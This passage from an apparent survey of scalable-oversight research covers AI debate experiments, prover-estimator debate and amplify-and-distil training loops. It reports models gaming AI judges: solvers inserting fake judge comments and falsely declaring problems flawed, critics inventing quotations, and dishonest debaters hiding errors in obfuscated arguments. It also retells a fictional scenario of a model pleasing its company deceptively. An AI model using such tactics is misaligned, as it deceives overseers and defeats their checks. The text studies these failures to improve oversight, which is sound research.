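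*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) got a better result by hiding the story from the judge. It compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time. With people as the experts, judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, against an estimated best possible score of 92.5 percent. With AI systems as the experts, judges scored 78 percent after debates and 80 percent after consultancies, a difference that could easily be chance. The models argued poorly for wrong answers, so judges could often see through a dishonest AI consultant without an opponent's help.

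Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because nobody contradicts the expert who is lying. Parrish and colleagues had used a harder one, judges who could look at the story themselves. The 84 percent accuracy also falls short of the 90 percent that Barnes and Christiano's team had aimed for in 2019. Judges who were at least 95 percent confident after a human debate were right only 88 percent of the time.

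In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues published a study with language models as debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the text, and that making the debaters more persuasive further improved the judges' accuracy. This was encouraging because greater skill in arguing could instead have helped the dishonest side more.

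### Where the gains came from

Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind tested debate more broadly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Carro and colleagues report that debate in these tests did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge had the same information as the debaters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) summarised the research up to then as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not.

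A debater who can quote from a hidden story gives the judge evidence, which would help even if the debater's argument were worthless. Parrish and colleagues' judges had gained from quotations but not from arguments. Jain and colleagues saw something similar when people fact-checked AI-written text. On sentences where an AI fact-checker was unsure, showing people its search results and evidence made them more accurate. Also showing them its explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much. Some of debate's measured benefit may therefore come from delivering evidence rather than from exposing bad reasoning. Delivering evidence would be less useful for supervising AI systems when overseers already have all the documents but cannot follow the reasoning.

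Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated two possible sources of improvement. They trained a model to debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories and compared the debates with three kinds of consultancy.

| What the judge received | Correct on easy questions | Correct on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 73.5% | 56.7% |
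| Two opposing consultants, judged separately and then combined | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Two opposing consultants, read side by side | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by nine points on both easy and hard questions. On the easy questions, reading a case for each side accounted for 8.7 of those points. On the hard ones it accounted for 5.3, leaving 3.7 for debate itself. Rebuttals do not seem to explain those 3.7 points, because judges were just as accurate after one turn of debate as after two.

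Two studies with human judges found gains on questions about the world rather than about a hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged claims about Covid-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while with consultancy, which uses a single AI adviser, accuracy fell slightly from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Among people who began with mainstream beliefs, consultancy reduced accuracy from 63.4 to 55.9 percent, so the adviser could talk people out of correct judgments.

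Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. They had about half the judges start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued about a related claim, such as whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or had only supported early research. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy did not help. When judges voted in groups with weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

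These improvements are real, but they started from a low base, and random guessing would score 50 percent. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one claim helped people judge another claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant, so their conclusion that the benefit carries over is premature.

Language models gained less from the same debates. When no false belief had been planted in advance, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. No way of combining several model judges significantly improved their accuracy. In panels of similar judges, minorities gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. More varied panels showed the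 opposite pattern. Amplification also relies on copies of one model, so copies that discuss an answer may persuade each other to give up a correct one.

The human studies fit the earlier pattern if judges can be disadvantaged by lacking knowledge as well as by not seeing a text. Claude Opus 4.5 had a large advantage in knowledge of mirror life over its human judges, but only a small one over GPT-5.2, which already answered most questions correctly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied judges who could see both the problem and the proposed answer. Debate helped them only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition should often hold when people oversee a more capable system. However, the paper also describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which success fell in every game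 as the overseen system became stronger, although debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) suggests dropping the contest between advisers. Instead, two advisers work together to reduce a disagreement to a simpler question that a weak judge can check. Judge accuracy improved by 12.9 percent on average, and by as much as 27.5 percent in some conditions. Like debate and amplification, the method searches for a small decisive question, but it does not reward either adviser for persuading the judge.

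### Training a model through debate

Most of these studies tested whether a debate helps a judge make a single decision. Training with debate is a harder test, because a model that receives thousands of verdicts can learn what the judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this problem in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model on the verdicts of an AI judge. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the task better.

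The task was competition mathematics, so the researchers could measure accuracy, but they did not use the correct answers in training. A solver wrote a solution, a critic argued that it was wrong, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. One model played both parts and learned from both. In a comparison run, the judge read the solution without a critic.

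Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments as if the judge had written them, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. It also declared problems flawed. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak.

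Peak accuracy was 72.6 percent without the critic and 74.7 percent with it. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed a little under half of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

Avoiding the decline matters more than the small two-point gain. On a task without known answers, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they cannot stop training in time.

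The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words fixed this, though that may be too short to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that without restrictions on the players, debate training will probably lead to a hacked judge. In a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the mathematics problems in that study were too easy for the model.

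When the judge was weakened by having to vote without reasoning first, the critic began inventing quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable, and nearly as accurate as the stronger judge's verdicts when the solver could not reply. But the solver's replies relied on capital letters and accusations, so the extra round improved the verdicts without producing the kind of argument that debate's supporters wanted.

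Another test is more worrying for the central claim of debate, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The researchers used the correct answers to train one version of the critic to classify solutions and another to convince the judge of the true verdict. The critic learned to classify solutions well but made only slow progress at convincing the judge. Saunders and colleagues had measured a related gap in 2022, when their model detected flaws that its critiques did not convey to people. A judge may change its verdicts too rarely or too unpredictably for the honest side to learn what persuades it.

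Kenton and colleagues also asked a lone solver to set out its work in short numbered steps, which is closer to what Ought had recommended. Its accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell quickly. Visible steps did not stop the solver from gaming the judge, but the judge graded the final answer, so this was not a full test of process supervision.

### What doubly-efficient debate promises

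These experiments reveal little about obfuscated arguments. Carro and colleagues' debates contained at most 600 words, too few to hide one error among thousands of steps. Researchers connected with the UK institute have acknowledged that studies since 2020 were too small to detect the problem. Most progress on hidden errors has come from theory.

The 2018 proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that assumption. "Doubly-efficient" refers to the paper's two goals. The honest model should win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of questions put to people should stay fixed however hard the problem is.

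Suppose a researcher asks a model to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The model must find the relevant studies, discard any with clear flaws and analyse the rest. Deciding whether a study has clear flaws takes human judgement, and a review might involve 500 such decisions. In a debate, one model writes out the whole review, including what it predicts an expert would say about each study. A second model points to one step it believes is wrong, and a person checks only that step. If the first model has lied anywhere, an honest opponent can point to the lie. The same rules work for predictions stated as probabilities, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras checked the proof of this in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

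The drawback is that somebody must write down the complete argument in steps that people can judge. A capable model might solve a problem in 1,000 steps of its own, each of which takes 1,000 human-sized steps to explain, so the full record would have a million steps. With recursion, the model could write its 1,000 steps, let the opponent choose one, and explain only that one in another 1,000, for a total of 2,000. But the opponent has to know which step to choose, so obfuscated arguments become a problem again.

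*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explored one way to prevent this. If the first model claims that it can tell where a large number's factors lie, the opponent can multiply two primes it has chosen, so that it knows the answer, and test a fresh copy of the first model on the product. For some problems, however, nobody can produce a convincing test question together with its answer. A reader also asked why the copy would not simply say that it did not know. The reply was that nobody had found a good way to formalise when two problems are similar enough for that answer to count against the model, and that a different protocol would follow.

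*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies whether a single model that answers a verifier's questions can offer comparable guarantees without an opponent.

### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

The promised protocol appeared in June 2025. In prover-estimator debate, described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the two models have different jobs. The prover answers a question and defends the answer. The estimator never has to find a flaw, only to express reasonable doubt about where one might be. The debate proceeds as follows:

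1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover bets on whether that probability is too high or too low, or declines to bet.
3. The prover lists a few subclaims that together settle the question.
4. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
5. The rules work out what these probabilities imply about the original question. The prover wins the bet if they differ from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted.
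6. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the question for the next round.
7. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

Let *p* be the estimator's earlier probability and *m* the probability that its new answers imply. Let *b* be +1 if the prover bet that *p* was too low, −1 if it bet that *p* was too high and 0 if it did not bet. The prover's average reward for the round is

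reward = w × b × (m − p)

The weight *w* grows each round, and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small reward at the start if its answer matches one sampled using the estimator's first probability.

Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify the false one. In the older kind of debate, the opponent would have to guess which subclaim to challenge.

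Here the estimator can reply that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. Taken together, these probabilities imply that the main answer is certainly wrong, which is what the estimator had already stated, so the prover wins nothing on the first check. Each subclaim on its own now has a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover picks one and bets that 90 percent is too low. If the next round reveals the truth, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

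0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting the other way also gains zero on average. The prover can gain on average only if it knows more than the estimator about where the error is, which it does not in an obfuscated argument.

Similarly, a code reviewer may be unable to find the bug in a huge, tangled function but still doubt that it works. Under the rules of prover-estimator debate, the programmer would have to answer that doubt, for example with tests, and the reviewer would not lose for failing to identify the faulty line.

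Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any prover there is an estimator that can limit a dishonest prover's winnings in this way with comparable computing effort, up to a factor that grows as 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims. The factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so each question must split into very few parts. The proof also does not provide a way to train the estimator. It constructs the estimator's probabilities by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, and obtaining those answers would take exponential computing power.

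### The stability condition

The protocol must also let an honest prover win. If the estimator lies about the main question, it has to keep its later probabilities consistent with the lie until it contradicts either its earlier answers or the human judge. Because the stakes rise every round, the prover's gain at that point outweighs its earlier losses. But this works only if the estimator cannot split one large lie into many small ones.

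Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the prover can find a stable way to split the question. Suppose each subclaim's answer is changed with a probability of at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

however those changes are related to one another. They give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, which makes ρ equal to 4. If each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority changes is at most 20 percent.

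An argument with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10. A lying estimator could assert that exactly one of the ten is wrong and give each a 90 percent chance of being right, just as the honest estimator did against the obfuscated argument. No rule based only on these probabilities can tell the two cases apart. The designers could set ρ to 10 to allow such arguments, but the training signal would become very weak. The number of debates needed to detect it grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels in the tree. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10, as many as the tree has endpoints.

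If no sufficiently stable argument exists, the protocol rejects the prover's case even if the answer is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They think stability is a natural requirement where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in science or law. They suggest having a program check any mathematical proofs, which usually lack stability, and using debate for the rest.

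The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false. Three researchers found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors. The definition given here is the one in the July 2026 revision.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for decomposition-based methods. She had always wanted to know how a judge could accept a long, delicate argument that is honest while rejecting one with a hidden flaw. In the 2020 example about prime factors, mathematicians can quickly become confident in the honest side's proof, but the new protocol cannot use that confidence. The protocol keeps dishonest arguments from winning partly by rejecting honest ones that resemble them, so Barnes found the word "avoiding" in the paper's title a bit misleading.

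The debate researchers replied that most people who worried about obfuscated arguments had not seen the problem this way, so a guarantee against dishonest provers should still be significant news to them. The revised paper kept its title. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already acknowledged in their announcement that they did not know whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The two sides largely agreed on experiments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges and a high standard of reliability instead of a statistically significant lead over a baseline, and the UK team hoped to run more studies with people and to build sets of questions likely to produce obfuscated arguments.

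On the evidence so far, Barnes's reading better describes what has been solved. The theorem removes the danger that a dishonest model wins by making its errors impossible to find. It leaves open how many true answers a developer would have to give up in return, which only experiments on real questions can measure.

Debate can also fail if the people at the bottom of the tree consistently misjudge some kinds of claim, for example by disbelieving anything that sounds negative, because a prover can steer the debate towards those claims. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal analyses of debate define correctness by human judgement, so the guarantees do not cover such mistakes. The debate researchers accepted that systematic bias is a big problem. They were particularly concerned about plans to use these methods on automated safety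 research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

Like amplification, prover-estimator debate recursively breaks hard claims into easier ones, until people can judge them. But no person chooses the subquestions or combines the answers, and the method never distils a completed tree into a new model. It also requires a more capable model at the start. Amplification was supposed to build up abilities that no single copy had, whereas an honest prover must already be able to answer every subclaim that comes up. Debate still can't elicit knowledge for which a model has no argument that people can judge, which is the subject of Christiano's later work.

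Brown-Cohen and colleagues report no training experiments with the protocol. They recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an estimator close to its best. Resolution's founders warn that debate is useless if its safe outcome exists in theory but training cannot reach it. They hope research on how neural networks learn will show when training can reach it.

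## Amplify-and-distil loops in the training of language models

Debate kept amplification's tree of questions but dropped the loop in which each model learns from the work of a slower team. Developers of language models mostly kept the loop instead, usually without the tree and often without the person, and used it to make models more capable.

### Many attempts and a checker

In its general form, the loop starts with a model that uses extra computation on a question, for example by reasoning at length, making many attempts or searching through possible moves. A person, a program or another model picks out the good answers, and the model is trained to give such answers straight away. The loop then repeats with the improved model.

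Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of answering any given question correctly, and a perfect checker looks at eight independent attempts. The chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

If training copied this result perfectly, the next model would answer 94 percent of the questions correctly on its first attempt. The checker is essential because a random pick from the eight attempts would still be right only 30 percent of the time.

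The example also assumes that the model's successes are partly luck. A model that always answers the same 30 percent of questions correctly and always fails the rest gains nothing from eight attempts. Real question sets fall between these two cases, and hard questions yield few correct answers to learn from. If the model has a 1 percent chance of answering a question correctly, eight attempts produce at least one correct answer only about 8 percent of the time.

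*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process mathematically. A better model produces more answers that pass the checker, so it has more to learn from in the next round, but the improvement eventually levels off. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, moving from easy questions to hard ones works better than training on a fixed mixture. Iterated amplification was supposed to progress in a similar order.

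But a checker can only choose among answers that a single copy of the model already gives. In the 2018 shuffling problem, by contrast, combining the answers to two easier questions produced the answer to a harder one, which the model might never have got right directly.

### Expert iteration and self-taught reasoning

The loop is older than the language models that now use it. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The expert was a slow search that ran 10,000 simulations before each move, and the apprentice was a neural network that learned to predict how the search would distribute those simulations among the possible moves. The network then guided the next search towards promising moves.

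A search guided by an early network won 97 percent of its games against the same search without a network. An unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent. The program had no knowledge of Hex beyond the rules. After more rounds, it beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, in 75.3 percent of games when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and in 59.3 percent when MoHex ran ten times as many.

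Anthony and colleagues explained that progress depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how closely the next apprentice matches the expert. Nguyen's explainer gave essentially the same condition for iterated amplification. In 2018 Christiano and colleagues called their method very similar to expert iteration, except that theirs has no external objective. DeepMind had developed expert iteration independently for AlphaGo Zero.

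*STaR*, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), applied the loop to written reasoning. The researchers, at Stanford and Google, started with a 6-billion-parameter model, ten examples of written reasoning, and 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday life with correct answers but no reasoning. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each question, and the researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer. They trained the original model on this reasoning, used the improved version to write the next batch, and repeated the process until progress stopped.

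The model had nothing to learn from in the questions it got wrong, so the researchers let it try those again with the answer as a hint. For example, on a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out, they told the model that the answer was "grocery cart", and it only had to write an explanation that led there. They then trained it on the explanation without the hint.

The final model answered 72.5 percent of the test questions correctly, compared with 73.0 percent for a model 30 times larger that was trained to answer without reasoning. Accuracy on additions of up to five digits reached 89.5 percent after 16 rounds. Before the first round, the model got less than 1 percent of two-digit sums right.

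Nobody checked the reasoning itself, so with five options per question, a pure guess passes the filter one time in five, along with whatever explanation the model wrote for it. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that in early tests, hints substantially increased the number of solutions with the right answer but faulty reasoning, so the team at Google DeepMind left hints out. The team sampled many solutions to each problem from versions of PaLM 2, trained on the correct ones and repeated the process. They used 7,500 competition mathematics problems and 2,342 programming problems, whose solutions a program can check.

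In their notation, p(y | x) is the probability that the current model gives answer y to question x, and r(x, y) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model trains to match a new distribution, q:

q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) × p(y | x)

This removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in the same proportions to each other. If the model never gives a certain answer to a question, p is zero and so is q. Training on that question cannot introduce the answer, though training on other questions may teach the model how to reach it.

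Models that trained on their own correct solutions improved more than models that trained on solutions written by people. But the gains shrank after a couple of rounds, perhaps because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems. Iterated amplification would have needed eleven rounds to reach the ten-level transit tree. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that training in the style of STaR also often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right. That would be a serious drawback in an assistant whose answers a person has to combine with other answers.

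### A written constitution as the standard

There is no answer key for whether a reply is harmful, so Anthropic had a model judge replies by principles that people had written. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) began with a model that had learned to be helpful but would also help with harmful requests. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then instructed it to point out what was harmful in its reply and rewrite it. In the revised reply, it called getting into the wifi an invasion of the neighbour's privacy and possibly illegal.

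For each of about 183,000 prompts, the model criticised and revised its reply four times, each time using one of 16 principles chosen at random. This extra work served as the amplification step. The researchers then trained a fresh model to produce the revised replies directly. Next, a model judged which of two replies was less harmful, and a preference model trained on those judgements provided the reward for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the judgements of helpfulness. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and Google DeepMind later combined it with debate.

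Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human feedback. It also explained its objections instead of giving evasive answers. But many of the written criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, and large models produced almost equally harmless revisions without them. Bai and colleagues kept the criticisms partly because they might make the model's decisions easier to understand.

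A judge that makes systematic mistakes passes them on to the model it trains. Suppose that out of every 100 answers, 30 are right, 63 are plainly wrong and 7 are wrong in ways the judge misses. If the model learns to copy the accepted answers perfectly, one round removes the plain errors, but 7 out of every 37 answers, or 19 percent, are still wrong. More rounds do not change that share. If the judge also rejects one right answer in ten, the undetected errors become more common every round and outnumber the right answers after 14 rounds. Real training does not follow this arithmetic exactly, but Bai and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained for too long. Their model became overly harsh, or answered most of the hostile prompts by telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

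Constitutional AI cites the 2018 amplification and debate papers as specific proposals for scaling supervision, one of its own goals, and thanks Christiano for discussions. It also says that AI supervision might work for very powerful systems if the supervisor's abilities keep pace with theirs and the supervisor "remains aligned with our intended goals". Christiano had tried to explain by induction why that condition would hold from one generation to the next. Constitutional AI assumes the condition holds, and the 2022 experiments did not use each finished assistant to supervise a more capable successor.

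### Reasoning models and the limits of self-training

Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, which DeepSeek used to train R1, resembles this loop with very short rounds. In both methods, the model makes several attempts and becomes more likely to repeat the successful ones. Singh and colleagues collected a set of solutions from one version of the model before training the next, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning keeps updating the model and takes each new batch of attempts from the latest version.

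Developers can then use the reasoning model's output to train a smaller or faster model, as DeepSeek did with R1. This is distillation in the usual sense, with a strong teacher and a weaker student. It becomes a loop only if the student helps to produce the next teacher. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that the teacher and student can also be the same model, and that such self-improvement works best where answers are easy to check. It gives the example of CURE, which trains one model to write both programs and the tests for them, without any correct programs to learn from.

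This kind of training can still substantially improve models that have already had a lot of it. In *SWE-1.7*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) describe how the coding company Cognition applied more reinforcement learning to the open model Kimi K2.7, raising its score on the company's own FrontierCode test from 30.1 to 42.3 percent. Cognition argued in July that such gains challenge the idea that training after the initial phase has a ceiling. In September, its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported that the same approach had raised the score of a newer and much larger model, Kimi K3, from 44.2 to 50.0 percent.

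*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) examined whether the loop creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. It trained a model without help from a stronger one, using puzzles in a small language for transforming strings of text, where a program could check every solution exactly. Self-training helped when the model had few attempts, but with enough attempts, the original model overtook the trained one in every training run.

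Suppose, for example, that the original model solves puzzle A half the time and puzzle B 2 percent of the time, while the trained model solves A 95 percent of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each puzzle, the trained model solves 47.5 percent on average and the original model 26 percent. With 200 attempts at each, the original model has a 98 percent chance of solving B, while the trained model still cannot solve it.

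That experiment used one narrow kind of puzzle, so it does not establish a limit for large models. Cognition's results are also inconclusive, since a higher score can come from greater reliability or from new abilities. Amplification was supposed to avoid this limit by combining answers.

*ReSAIL* (2026) studied agents that learn from their own experience, where repeated rounds can also stall. In training, the agent acts with extra information that it will not have later, much like the hints in STaR, and then learns to act the same way without it. Repeating this with a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks did not guarantee continued improvement. The paper proposes choosing more carefully which steps the agent should learn from.

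### Deep Cogito takes up the name

In April 2025 the San Francisco start-up Deep Cogito announced language models trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)", which its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) called "a scalable and efficient alignment strategy for general superintelligence". The amplification step used more computation to reach better answers, for example by reasoning at length, checking answers or sampling several responses. The distillation step trained the model to reach those answers with less computation.

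A small team at Deep Cogito made the company's first five models in about 75 days, starting from Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. The company reported that the largest outperformed Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had distilled from a model almost six times its size. *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) followed in July with models of up to 671 billion parameters. The company said the eight models it had trained by then had cost less than $3.5 million in total.

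Deep Cogito argued that most progress in reasoning models had come from letting them search for longer. It wanted its models to develop better intuition and guess where a line of reasoning would lead without writing it out. For the 671-billion-parameter model, it rewarded the reasoning itself as well as the final answer, to discourage wandering. The model matched a recent version of DeepSeek's R1 with reasoning 60 percent shorter. In November, Deep Cogito's *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) called this method process supervision. Ought had wanted process supervision so that people could understand and correct each step, whereas Deep Cogito used it to reduce the number of steps a model needs, which also leaves people less to read.

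It is hard to tell how much the loop contributed. The European Open Source AI Index found the finished weights of the v2.1 model but no training code or peer-reviewed paper. The company's comparisons with other models do not separate the loop's effect from those of the training data, the starting model and other choices. Deep Cogito says the method works on all kinds of task, not just mathematics and programming, but it has not explained how the system picks the better answer when no program can check the answers.

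Deep Cogito argues that the method gets past the limits of the overseer. Christiano also wanted to get past those limits, but by giving the overseer better help. Deep Cogito's description of the method includes no overseer, and its announcements report results on mathematics, science, coding and factual questions but no test of whether the loop preserves the models' aims. The 2025 releases therefore show that the name and the two steps are useful to a commercial developer, but are not evidence about Christiano's safety argument. SiliconANGLE's *Deep Cogito raises $43M to develop self-improving AI models* (2026) reported in August that the company had raised more than $56 million.

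### The AI 2027 scenario and the loops of 2026

Other writers had begun to use the term in the same way. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warned that spending much more computation on running models during training could lead to "a form of recursive self-improvement via iterated distillation and amplification". AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast of AI development published in April 2025, explained the method with a diagram from Ord and gave it a central part in the story.

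In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, has thousands of copies of its model Agent-2 working as researchers. In March 2027 the copies help the company find a more efficient way to train models on high-effort solutions. The next model, Agent-3, thinks for longer, uses tools and consults other copies, and reinforcement learning then trains it to reach the same conclusions faster. According to AI 2027, early versions of the method had worked for years on tasks with clear answers. The fictional breakthrough comes when models become good enough at judging less clear-cut work, such as the quality of a finished product.

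The loop produces a superhuman programmer, and OpenBrain's safety team starts aligning it the following month as a separate job. The team uses debate, monitoring by weaker models and other methods, but Agent-3 ends up doing what looks good to the company rather than what is good. In the scenario, iterated amplification thus leads to the failure that Christiano had designed it to prevent. The scenario is fiction and is not evidence about the method, but it shows how much the meaning of the term had changed by 2025.

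By late 2026, real systems had taken over more parts of the loop. In August, Ornith (2026) announced a family of open models that propose their own tasks, write the supporting programs, or scaffolds, for each task, and produce the attempts that reinforcement learning uses to improve them. The largest scored 86.1 on a test of terminal work, compared with 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8, and 56.0 on a software engineering test where Opus scored 59.0. In November, doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) described an agent that intervenes while a neural network is training. The agent inspects the network's internal state, diagnoses what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, objective, update rule or architecture. It also builds the tools it needs for this.

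Anthropic's experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 improved the alignment of an early Opus 4.8 came closer to AI 2027's description of models that train their successors. An agent that can change a network's objective, as doubleAI's can, partly decides what counts as good performance. Iterated amplification reserved that decision for a person.

### How much of the original survives

| Loop | Who or what defines a good answer | Whether a person can follow the steps | What should preserve alignment |
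|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | A person who splits questions and combines answers | Yes in training, but the finished model may work differently | The person's part in every round |
| Expert iteration | The rules of the game | Hardly, with thousands of simulations per move | Nothing |
| Self-taught reasoning | An answer key or a program | Yes, but nobody checks them | Nothing |
| Constitutional AI | A model that applies written principles, plus people's ratings of helpfulness | Yes, though many criticisms are wrong | The principles and the human ratings |
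| Reasoning models | Mostly automatic checks | Partly, since the text can omit what decided the answer | Separate training outside the loop |
| Deep Cogito's models | Not published | Less and less, as reasoning becomes intuition | The announcements describe no safeguard |
| Ornith-1.5 | Rewards on tasks the model proposes | In principle, by reading the tasks, scaffolds and attempts | Nothing in the loop; it aims at capability |

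The first column of answers matters most because Christiano designed amplification for questions that have no answer key, while its successors have done best where a key exists. Their success is good evidence that a model can improve by learning from answers it produced using more computation, but much weaker evidence that the loop would work with human judgement as the only standard.

More of these methods resemble iterated amplification than descend directly from it. Deep Cogito, Ord and AI 2027 use Christiano's term, and Constitutional AI cites his paper among the proposals for scaling supervision. STaR names expert iteration as its inspiration, and Singh and colleagues place their method in the same family, so these methods are better described as relatives of iterated amplification than as descendants. Pan and colleagues attributed the July gains to better infrastructure, more stable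 training, better data and new techniques for long tasks. Developers would probably have arrived at most of these loops even if Christiano had never proposed iterated amplification.

None of them tests the hope that good intentions would pass from a team to the model that learns from it. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a study from the company CTGT, bears on part of that question. It used a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to teach financial reasoning to an American one. The teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched control questions. The student became better at finance but showed no similar censorship. Another student, trained on its own outputs, reached the same financial score as one with a more advanced Chinese teacher.

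CTGT, which sells AI for finance, presented this as reassuring for companies that want to learn from Chinese models. The result is less reassuring for iterated amplification, because a student that can pick up a teacher's skill without its unwanted habits might also pick up the skill without its good intentions. But the training material was about finance, so the student may have had little chance to learn the teacher's attitude to politics. Amplification was meant to train on a wide range of questions, which would pass on more of the teacher's behaviour, though not necessarily its aims.

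## Whether iterated amplification should be revived

Nobody has yet shown that iterated amplification works when a person's judgement is the only standard. In 2025 Jain and colleagues listed it among several oversight methods "not yet evaluated on realistic tasks". OpenAI's book-summarising study came closest, but it left out parts of the scheme. The disagreement about reviving the scheme is therefore mainly about what a proper test would find and whether that test would be worth running.

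### The case for trying again

Ought's experiments with people did not settle the matter, since most participants had too little practice or time. *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?*, a short question posted online, adds that Ought concentrated on subproblems that people could finish quickly, though the scheme does not require subproblems to be that small. If so, Ought's difficulties are weak evidence about how a version with larger subproblems would perform.

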